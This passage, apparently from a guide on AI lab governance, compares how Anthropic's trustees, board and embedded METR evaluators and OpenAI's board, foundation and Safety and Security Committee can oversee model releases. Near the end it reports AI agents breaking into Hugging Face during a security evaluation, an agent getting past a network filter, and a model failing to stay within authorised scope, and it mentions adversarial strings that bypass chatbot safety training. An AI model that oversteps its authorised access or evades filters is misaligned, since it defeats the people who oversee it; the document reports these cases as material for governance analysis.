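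Boeing's board shows that independent directors don't guarantee good oversight. Nearly all of them were outsiders, but after the first crash they relied on the chief executive's account of whether the plane was safe. Anthropic's trustees could fill all four of their board seats with people who had never met the founders, and those directors could still make the same mistake if they heard only from Dario Amodei and his staff.

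### Evaluators inside the company

Risk Reports, briefings and quarterly updates pass through management before an overseer sees them. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let outsiders in to look for themselves. By 15 October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on risk, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

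METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to those redactions without revealing the redacted material. METR is also less dependent on Anthropic than a paid auditor. According to NDTV, it runs on donations and takes no payment for evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

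Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The failed test in the Monday example concerned a biological weapon, so Anthropic could stop the most relevant outside expert from publishing. Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and the two already ran a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

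The reported terms do not give METR a way to report directly to the directors or trustees. They can read what METR publishes, and nothing suggests that Anthropic would stop them from calling METR's researchers. But Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Unlike METR, those examiners work for an agency that can order the bank to change and that sends its findings to the bank's directors as well as its managers.

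The team is also small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. They could still find a serious problem, but if they reported none, that would be weak evidence that a model had none.

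A separate METR project shows that overseers could miss important evidence if they saw only published findings. After about 11 weeks with internal data and staff interviews, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

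That is a good reason to keep the evidence from the public, but not from directors and trustees, whom the company already trusts with secrets. It is unclear whether they have read the complete version.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, from reading her colleagues' report, that Anthropic had already crossed its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). METR's report may not have prompted this disclosure, since Anthropic had already warned that it might soon meet the threshold.

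Outside review is required when a Risk Report covers a model past this threshold and the public version omits important information. But Anthropic based its determination on the models it expects to build, and does not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has met the threshold. The next Risk Report may therefore not require a review, in which case the trustees would have to request one.

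Anthropic also acknowledged to investors that it had not always noticed promptly when its progress sped up. Directors are unlikely to learn in time about something the executives have missed, which is another reason to want evaluators who can speak to the board.

### What a study of banks found

Banks offer some evidence that internal risk controls can do more than satisfy a court. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored more than 70 large US bank holding companies on the strength of their risk management between 1995 and 2010. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive paid close to what the chief executive earned. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and included an independent director with banking experience.

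Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better returns and lower tail risk during it. The researchers measured tail risk as the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was followed by lower tail risk in the next, even when the researchers compared each bank with itself over time.

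The score combines several features, so the study cannot show how much a busy committee or a powerful risk officer achieves alone. A bank that becomes more cautious may both promote its risk officer and cut risky lending, without one causing the other. Stockholders also share the losses that the study measured, which gives them a reason to support strict controls. They would lack that reason if the harm fell mainly on strangers.

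Anthropic would get a mixed score on this index. As a co-founder, McCandlish has more standing than most banks' risk officers, and the chief executive could not easily ignore him. But his stock and his part in the founders' control make him less independent. The nearest equivalent to a director with banking experience would be one with a career in AI safety, and the safety and risk committee has no such member. It is not known how often the committee meets.

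### Documents to ask for

A company may have good reasons to keep some of these documents confidential, but it should still be able to confirm that they exist and describe what they cover.

- **The safety and risk committee's charter.** If there is none, the members may have no right to see test results or hire experts without management's help.
- **The committee's meeting dates and attendance.** If it doesn't meet before major releases, it is probably reviewing decisions after the executives have made them.
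- **The list of what directors receive before a release.** Without a list, the executives decide each time what to send. The list should include failed test runs as well as the summary.
- **The schedule and agendas of the trustees' briefings.** If the company cannot produce them, "regularly" may mean whenever management finds it convenient.
- **METR's terms of access.** If they don't let its staff meet directors and trustees without executives present, overseers may learn of a problem only when METR publishes.
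- **The annual outside review of compliance with the policy.** Anthropic has promised to commission one about once a year. If nobody can produce it, the company may be neglecting its own procedures.
- **The Trust's own account of its work.** Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) closes with a commentary from the trustees. If they never describe what they asked for or whether they received it, readers cannot tell whether they have used their right to information.

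## See what happened when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive

OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 because they no longer believed what he told them. Four days later the board agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats. Nobody seriously disputed the board's legal power to dismiss him, so the episode tests how much that power is worth when staff and investors refuse to accept a decision.

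### A nonprofit board and its ties

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. It needed more money for computing than it could raise as a charity, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. The nonprofit's board controlled both, as Lawfare explains. Microsoft, the largest investor, put in another $10 billion in 2023 but elected no directors. The board chose its own members and no stockholder could remove them, so they had stronger formal protection than Anthropic's directors.

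Fan and Nguyen's law-journal article on the episode lists six directors at the time of the dismissal. Three worked at the company: Altman, president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. None of the independent directors held equity in OpenAI.

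Toner and McCauley had links to the AI safety community. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley sat on the board of a British charity that housed effective altruist organisations. Sutskever helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. D'Angelo had no obvious link to AI safety.

Critics worry that Anthropic's overseers will be too gentle with its founders because of their network ties. Toner's ties, by contrast, were to a competitor of the company she oversaw. She was connected to Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder is married to Anthropic's Daniela Amodei, and in October 2023 she published a paper that was more favorable to Anthropic than to OpenAI. These ties did not stop her from confronting Altman, but they made it easy to portray her as a partisan. Two years later, OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about them while he was under oath.

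### How four votes became a majority

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of his October 2025 testimony that a reader posted on LessWrong. He waited because removal did not seem feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Three of the board's nine members left for various reasons between the start of 2023 and July, which lowered the majority needed to remove Altman from five votes to four.

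That autumn, two executives told the independent directors that they did not trust Altman, Toner recalled in a 2024 interview transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. The directors asked Sutskever for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email, with screenshots that came mostly or entirely from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

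Toner gave a similar reason for telling almost nobody beforehand except the board's lawyers. She expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine the board as soon as he suspected anything. The secrecy probably made the vote possible, but it left the directors with hardly any allies when they announced his dismissal.

### What the directors said he had withheld

Toner gave four examples in the interview. She said the directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as having no financial interest in the company. She also said that he gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes and that, after her paper appeared, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. Sutskever's testimony complicates this last complaint, because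 he thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and had supported her removal at one point.

In May 2026, jurors in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI heard testimony in which McCauley described the same loss of trust. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she was concerned about resistance to oversight, lies, and warnings from senior leaders. She had believed in OpenAI's structure when she joined, but it depended on executives keeping the board informed.

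One allegation closely resembles the example of the Monday release. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether a colleague, Jason Kwon, thought a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go through a safety review. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said no board could accept a chief executive who skipped such a review and lied about it, even if the model proved safe. But Schizer assumed the allegation was true. Sutskever had heard it from Murati, had not asked Kwon, and admitted he did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

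### Five days in November

The board announced the dismissal on a Friday. In a statement published by OpenAI (2023), it said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered its work, but it gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive, and Brockman was to lose the chair but keep his job. He resigned within hours, and three more people left that night, including the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

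McCauley testified that the directors then heard Altman and Brockman were telling employees there had been "an evil coup". OpenAI's executives warned the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her answer was defensible in principle, because a nonprofit meant to benefit humanity could conclude that its own company was doing harm. But she was speaking to people whose jobs and savings depended on the company, and she had shown them no evidence of harm.

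That weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call about it, and the talks soon ended. Sutskever remembered Toner as the director who most supported the merger. According to Marketing AI Institute, she has denied arranging the call and disputes that the other directors favoured a merger. Either way, the call gave Altman's supporters another reason to suspect the board of favouring a rival.

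By Sunday Murati was working for Altman's return, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he would hire Altman, Brockman and colleagues who wanted to join them, hours before Microsoft's shares resumed trading. Sutskever had stayed off the internet for most of the weekend and did not at first know of Microsoft's plans, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

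On Monday more than 500 OpenAI employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. The company had about 770 employees, and more than 750 eventually signed, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Both Murati and Sutskever signed.

Many of these employees were about to sell some of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale in doubt. Suppose, with invented figures, that an employee expected to sell shares for $2 million, and that Altman's return would raise the chance of the sale going ahead from 20% to 90%. His return would be worth an average of $1.4 million to that employee (0.7 × $2 million).

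Toner thought money was only one motive. She said some employees loved their teams or their work, and others feared retaliation if Altman returned and found they had not supported him. Anyone who expected him to win had a reason to sign, whatever they thought of him. The number of signatures therefore shows how strong the pressure was, but probably overstates how many employees thought the directors were wrong.

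On Tuesday night the directors agreed to reinstate Altman. The new board consisted of D'Angelo; Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. As concessions to the old directors, Altman returned without a seat on the board and accepted an outside investigation. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer.

The investigation allowed Altman to rejoin the board in March 2024. Three directors joined with him, all of whom had held senior positions at large organisations. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. By the end of 2024 OpenAI had disbanded her team and another that studied how to keep advanced AI under human control.

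### Altman's answer and the WilmerHale review

Altman denied under oath that he had tried to deceive the board. He blamed "misunderstandings" and criticised how the directors had handled his removal, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Taylor and Summers had also defended him in 2024, writing that they had found him highly forthcoming in six months of close contact. They added that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. The launch details may explain why Altman saw no need to warn the board, but they do not address Toner's other examples.

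Taylor and Summers also oversaw the investigation, which they assigned to the law firm WilmerHale. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, but OpenAI published only a summary of its findings. WilmerHale concluded that the board's public statement had accurately described its reasons and that the board had acted within its broad discretion. It also found that the directors had moved too quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without letting Altman respond. The firm added that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

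That last finding does not settle whether the dismissal was reasonable, because a board can have good reason to replace a chief executive even when his conduct does not oblige it to. The full report might, but outsiders cannot read it. Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, so they had some reason to hope the deal would prove sound. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence.

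WilmerHale also found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner's account is compatible with this. She claimed that the board could no longer judge how well the company's safety processes worked, because it could not rely on the person who described them. She did not claim that it had found a dangerous model. The directors acted because they could not trust the information they were given, before any particular release forced them to decide.

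The trial added sworn testimony but did not decide who was right. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

Several witnesses supported the directors' account. Murati testified that Altman had told different people opposite things and had at times deceived her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever stood by his view that Altman had shown a pattern of lying, even though his own stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. These ties make him more credible, because he had little to gain by damaging the company. But much of what he knew came from Murati, so their agreement is weaker evidence than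 if they had learned the same things separately.

### Three explanations for the reversal

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman. They held a majority, their vote took effect, and he returned only because they agreed to it. WilmerHale's finding that they had acted within their discretion supports this. But they had no way to make employees stay or to keep Microsoft from hiring them, which may be why they failed.

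More evidence suggests that the directors used their power badly. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. His memo suggested several people the directors could interview, but he didn't recall discussing those interviews with the directors. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the dismissal. The interim chief executive the directors chose had supplied much of the evidence against her predecessor, but she soon sided with him.

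Better preparation may not have saved the decision. Interviewing more executives would have increased the risk that Altman found out, and publishing the evidence could have exposed people who feared him. The directors could still have shown some of it privately to senior staff, or hired a respected investigator before they voted. But Murati and Sutskever knew the evidence better than almost anyone and both signed the letter, so a more detailed announcement would probably not have persuaded 750 of their colleagues to hold out.

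Their behaviour fits better with the third explanation, that any board would have faced staff and investors who could leave. An employee who quits alone loses a job and perhaps some shares, but has little reason to stay if nearly everyone else is leaving. Microsoft made a mass departure believable by offering staff a place to continue the same work together. Sutskever could think that Altman deserved dismissal and still want him back, because he was sure that destroying OpenAI would not serve its mission.

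Even so, nobody found out how many employees would have left, because the board gave in first. Signing the letter did not commit anyone to take a job at Microsoft. If the directors had held out for two weeks, they might have kept enough staff to continue, or they might have lost almost everyone.

The staff's ability to leave probably mattered most, and the board's poor preparation gave them more reason to leave. Because both factors were present, separating their effects reliably would require another case, in which a board prepared well for a dismissal and staff could leave just as easily. The case does show that legal control over the chief executive's job is not always enough, and that directors with safety ties and no equity will sometimes act against a powerful founder, but it can't show how often either will happen. It also reveals little about how employees would react to an alarming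 test result, which they could check for themselves more easily than a complaint about the chief executive's honesty.

### What each explanation predicts for Anthropic

If OpenAI's directors failed for lack of power, Anthropic's would be in a worse position, because the founders and employees could overrule the Trust without anyone threatening to leave.

If inexperience was the problem, Anthropic's board should do better, because its Trust-appointed directors have far more experience running large companies than Toner or McCauley had. They would be more likely to document their reasons, line up a successor and prepare an announcement employees could believe. Anyone judging the board can ask whether it has an emergency succession plan that does not rely on another founder.

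But being listed would make some of OpenAI's mistakes harder to avoid. WilmerHale criticised the directors for giving important stakeholders no notice. Under federal rules, a listed company generally can't privately give material news to investors who might trade on it unless they agree to keep it confidential. Anthropic's directors could warn Amazon or Google on those terms, but each person they told would increase the risk of a leak. The company would also have to report the dismissal publicly within four business days.

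If OpenAI's board reversed its decision because staff and investors could leave, good preparation would help Anthropic only a little. Its employees also own valuable shares, and they would see the market's reaction within minutes. At a valuation of $2 trillion, a 10% fall would erase about $200 billion. Companies often bar employees from selling shares for up to six months after a listing. Employees who can't sell while their shares fall may have the strongest reason to demand a quick reversal.

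Amazon and Google could each offer jobs to Anthropic's employees, as Microsoft did to OpenAI's in 2023, because both develop AI and own huge amounts of computing capacity. Neither could easily absorb the whole staff, but losing a few hundred researchers and engineers might seriously damage Anthropic. Anthropic's seven co-founders might also all leave together, whereas at OpenAI Sutskever initially stayed when Altman and Brockman left.

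However, Anthropic's employees might react more calmly than OpenAI's did. Anthropic's shares trade every day, so employees would not be waiting for a single private sale that the dismissal could cancel. Once they are free to sell, they can do so without first forcing the chief executive's return. In the Monday example, the testers and safety staff would also already know about the failed runs. If the directors dismissed Dario Amodei for hiding those results, some of the people best placed to lead a walkout would have reason to stay.

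## Find out who outside the company can enforce its mission

Directors and trustees can both miss a danger or choose not to act on it. In Anthropic's case, hardly anyone except the company and its stockholders could then go to court to enforce the mission. In OpenAI's case, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could also do so, because a nonprofit controls the company and states supervise nonprofits.

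### Who can take Anthropic's trustees to court

Most trusts have beneficiaries, such as the grandchildren for whom a trustee invests a family's money. Beneficiaries can sue a trustee who neglects them. Anthropic's Trust is a purpose trust, which pursues an aim instead of benefiting particular people. Its trustees must use their powers to make sure the company balances profit, its mission and the interests of the people it affects. Those people are not legal beneficiaries, so someone else has to hold the trustees to that aim.

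Delaware law lets a trust agreement name who can enforce it. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's agreement named the company itself and groups of stockholders who had held enough of its equity for long enough, but they didn't give the percentage or the holding period. Readers can check both in the trust agreement that Anthropic filed in October 2026, and see whether the company has added an enforcer who represents the public.

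Neither of the original enforcers has much reason to challenge trustees who do nothing. Suppose the trustees learn about the failed test runs before Monday's release and let the release go ahead. The company could sue them, but its chief executive wants the release. The large stockholders could also sue to make the trustees press for a delay, but a delay would probably lower the value of the stockholders' own shares.

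Both would have a stronger motive to enforce the Trust if the trustees replaced directors to force the delay. They could argue that the trustees had neglected stockholders' financial interests, which the Trust's purpose also covers. The right to enforce the Trust is therefore more likely to deter trustees from intervening than to make them intervene.

Amazon might qualify as an enforcer even though its Class N shares generally carry no votes, because the test Morley and colleagues describe is based on equity. Rijo reports that Amazon has capped its stake at 12%, and that both Amazon and Google release some of their funding to Anthropic only when Anthropic reaches certain milestones. Google can tie $30 billion to revenue targets. Investors with these terms would seldom want a court to slow Anthropic down.

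Delaware's attorney general can act for the beneficiaries of charities, but she probably has no similar role for Anthropic's Trust, because the statute it was formed under covers noncharitable purposes.

The trustees could enforce their own right to request information because it comes from a contract with the company. Anthropic may refuse some requests, for example to protect confidential customer information or to avoid work clearly out of proportion to the benefit. If the trustees thought a refusal was unjustified, they could sue, but they could usually get the information faster through the directors they had elected.

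### Who can sue over the balancing duty

Stockholders can also sue Anthropic's directors for failing to balance profit against the mission and the people the company affects. Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations normally requires the plaintiffs to own, together, at least 2% of the company's shares. At a listed company, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

At a valuation of $2 trillion, 2% of Anthropic would be worth $40 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies. That is one millionth of the company, or just under 18,000 shares at the opening price of $111.50. Before the listing, only the largest holders could have met the test. Now many employees probably can, and small investors can combine their holdings, so a thousand people with 18 shares each would just qualify.

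On a literal reading of the statute, the Trust itself probably could not sue a director for failing to balance the mission against other interests, because its single Class T share is far below 2% of all shares and has no obvious market value. The trustees can, however, remove a director who ignores the mission.

Most suits of this kind would be derivative, meaning that stockholders sue on the company's behalf. Besides owning enough stock, they must generally have held shares when the directors made the decision they are challenging. They must also either ask the board to bring the case or show why its members could not consider the request impartially.

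The directors would then have a strong defence. Under the statute, they meet the balancing duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and some person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. In the Monday example, directors who read the failed runs and accepted the argument about a more dangerous rival would very likely win. If they had never seen the runs, a stockholder could argue that the decision was uninformed. But Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on what executives tell them, so a stockholder would have the strongest case against directors who had ignored an obvious warning or asked no questions.

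Even a successful suit might achieve little. Delaware lets companies protect directors from paying damages for most failures of care, and that protection normally extends to the balancing duty. A judge could order the company to hold back a model, but only if someone sued before the release, and ordinary stockholders usually wouldn't hear about the model before customers did.

Judges have also had few chances to interpret the duty at large companies. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* names Warby Parker, Lemonade and Veeva Systems among the few publicly traded public benefit corporations, all of them much smaller than Anthropic. Experts cited in the article say Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. A stockholder would struggle to prove that the company had failed by a measure it had chosen.

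Charities that own Anthropic stock can meet the threshold to sue and exist to do good, which may make them better placed to sue than ordinary investors. But Rijo found that two charities had given Dario Amodei irrevocable proxies, which let him vote their shares. These two may still have the right to sue, since a proxy over votes doesn't normally transfer it, but they seem unlikely to use it against the person they trusted with their votes.

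### What people without shares can do

The mission is supposed to protect everyone, but someone who owns no Anthropic stock cannot sue over the balancing duty. Under Delaware's statute, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Someone harmed by a model could still sue the company under ordinary injury law, but only after the harm, so such a lawsuit is little use against a catastrophe.

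California can enforce some of Anthropic's promises. Under a state law that took effect in January 2026, large AI developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic takes in that much about every 15 minutes, based on its revenue for the year to September 2026. A public finding that it had broken its own rules would probably hurt the company more than the fine. But the company writes the framework and can revise it, and a dangerous release may not violate it.

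### What OpenAI conceded to Delaware and California

OpenAI's original 2024 restructuring plan would have ended its nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October and coordinated with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. Both had authority over the plan because OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and held charitable assets in California. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

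After pressure from both offices, OpenAI kept the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control. In October 2025 it turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, through a recapitalisation, a change in the kinds of shares a company has and who holds them. After both offices obtained conditions, Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan.

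The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, through a special class of stock that OpenAI calls Class N. Anthropic uses the same name for shares that generally have no vote. The foundation can also remove directors, but the agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI describes only the power to appoint as "sole". Readers can check the company's charter to see whether other stockholders can also remove a director.

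The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or, with limited exceptions, create other shares that vote on directors. The foundation could give up its special stock, but that would be its own board's decision. Anthropic's trustees have weaker protection, because the founders and employees can overrule them.

On safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, while Anthropic's directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests in every decision, including whether to release a model that failed a test. If OpenAI faced the Monday release, its directors could not treat the large contract as a reason to go ahead. They could still consider the chief executive's argument about the rival, because it concerns humanity's benefit. The rule would not apply if the directors treated the release date as a commercial question, so its effect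 depends heavily on who decides which questions concern safety.

The conditions gave OpenAI one year to have at least two foundation directors who were not also directors of the company. On an eight-member foundation board, the other six could still serve on both boards, and they would be responsible for removing themselves from the company's board if it failed. The deadline passed in October 2026, and comparing the two boards' members would show whether OpenAI met it.

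Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training to remind them that their duties are to the mission and not to private interests. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training. It could help a director who was confused about the two roles, but it would do less for one who had to review a release for the foundation after approving it for the company.

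### The committee that can stop a release

Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to fix a problem before releasing a model, or stop the release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI also agreed to a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. In the Monday example, the committee could order the eight-week delay itself, without replacing any directors or dismissing the chief executive.

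Zico Kolter chaired the committee when the conditions took effect. He is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies how AI systems fail under attack. In 2023 he and his colleagues showed that adding strings of apparent gibberish to a request could bypass the safety training of several leading chatbots. He would be more likely than most directors to ask how hard the testers had tried to make a model fail. He also co-founded Gray Swan, which tests AI systems for weaknesses, and this could compromise his independence if OpenAI is a customer.

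The chair must belong to the foundation's board and may not serve on the company's. He can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, so he can hear executives explain a release. He also receives everything the company's directors regularly get, plus any other safety information they are given. But if executives left the failed runs out of the board's papers, the conditions would not require anyone to send them to him. He would have to ask for them, using the foundation's separate right to reasonable access to the company's staff, research and models. If the foundation and the company disagree about what the foundation needs, the foundation's board decides.

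Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise a campaign against the restructuring, called the committee's power and the rule that directors consider only the mission "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

### What the attorneys general can enforce

California's agreement gives the state a contract it can enforce, in addition to its general power over charities. A court in San Francisco would hear any dispute, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The foundation must give the state at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material cut in the foundation's rights. The attorney general can hire experts to examine such a change and charge the foundation for the reasonable cost. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and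 members of a foundation committee must be available twice a year.

OpenAI does not have to notify the attorney general of an ordinary model release, though. The attorney general could learn about the failed runs at the next quarterly meeting, after customers had used the model for weeks. The state can much more easily stop OpenAI from abolishing the Safety and Security Committee than make the committee use its power well.

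It would also be hard to win a suit against the committee for approving a release, because courts usually defer to directors who study a question honestly and reach a debatable answer. Unlike Anthropic's stockholders, an attorney general would not have to sue as an owner, because the foundation's directors owe duties to the mission and its public beneficiaries.

The attorneys general have interests besides enforcing OpenAI's mission. California's agreement emphasizes the company's jobs and its contribution of more than $1 billion a year to the state's economy, and the first condition requires OpenAI to keep its headquarters there. If an attorney general pressed the company too hard, the state could lose some of these benefits, and the attorney general could be blamed. Both attorneys general are elected, and both states held elections for the office in November 2026. A successor could be either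 more or less interested in AI safety.

Jesse Fried, who has warned about the self-appointed guardians at both companies, told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it difficult to go public at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see it ask the attorneys general for changes to the agreement. California could agree to them, since the two parties to a contract can rewrite it, and the public could not veto the changes.

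Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen doubts that the foundation will use its powers. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 is a counterexample, though the board reversed it within days, which gives Weissman some support. Employees had threatened to leave, and neither attorney general's conditions would stop them from doing so again.

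### Whether the committee was behind OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, covering its most capable models, after an agent got past a network filter. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

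The Safety and Security Committee can require decisions like these, but a pause alone isn't evidence that the committee ordered one. Executives might have acted on their own after an embarrassing break-in, or because they expected the committee or an attorney general to insist. If they expected outside pressure, oversight would still have succeeded, even without an order.

Evidence that the committee caused the pauses would be a dated decision that came before the company's own, or an account of the committee overruling an executive. For the attorneys general, it would be a letter or meeting that changed OpenAI's plans. Without such evidence, the pauses show that OpenAI will sometimes stop expensive work, but not that an overseer made it stop.

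Such evidence may be hard to get. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask the company to delay a release until it had dealt with a risk. He would not say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential. Confidentiality may help executives speak openly to the committee, but it also prevents the public from knowing whether the committee intervenes often or has never done so.

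### Trustees with a share, or a nonprofit under state supervision

Both companies rely on a small group that chooses its own successors, but they differ in what the group can do directly and in who can step in when it fails.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the company's directors | Trustees elect four of seven | The foundation appoints all of them |
| Can the overseers stop a release themselves? | No, they must act through directors | Yes, through the Safety and Security Committee |
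| Do overseers also serve as company directors? | No | Most may |
| Who can go to court if they do nothing? | The company and qualifying stockholders | Two attorneys general |
| Who can weaken their powers? | Founders and employees together | The foundation itself, usually after notice to the states |

On paper, OpenAI has the stronger arrangement for the Monday release. Its committee can delay the model directly, and the founders and staff can't vote to cancel that power. A public official can also defend the committee if the company tries to weaken it.

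Anthropic keeps its overseers further from the business than OpenAI does. Its trustees never have to judge a decision they made as directors, and they own no stock. OpenAI's foundation received about 26% of the new company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. That money is for charity, but the foundation would have less to give away if a long delay lowered the company's value.

This separation would matter more if someone else could act when Anthropic's trustees did not. An attorney general who thought OpenAI's foundation had abandoned its mission could sue on the public's behalf, though the case could be slow and its outcome uncertain. A member of the public with the same complaint about Anthropic would have to own $2 million of its stock and persuade a judge that no sensible director could have made the decision.

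## Look for decisions the Anthropic trust changed

Hardly anyone outside Anthropic can sue its trustees, so the public has to judge them by what they do. Anthropic designed the Trust to hold directors accountable at "key junctures", when the company's decisions would have consequences far beyond the company. In 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, responded to break-ins by its own models, listed on the stock market and delayed the training of its next model. An active overseer would probably have had a view on all four. Public accounts mostly credit these decisions to executives or staff, and it is unclear whether the trustees changed any of them.

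### The pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026 a new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect without the old pledge to pause. When Anthropic announced the first version in 2023, it said the policy implicitly required it to temporarily stop training more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up. People later disagreed about whether Anthropic had to stop even if other companies did not. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* thought it would be odd to read a promise to delay as applying only if other companies delayed too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) supports the commenter's reading, since it describes the old commitment as holding "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

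One of the remaining promises is that Anthropic will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It may pause in other situations, but it no longer has to.

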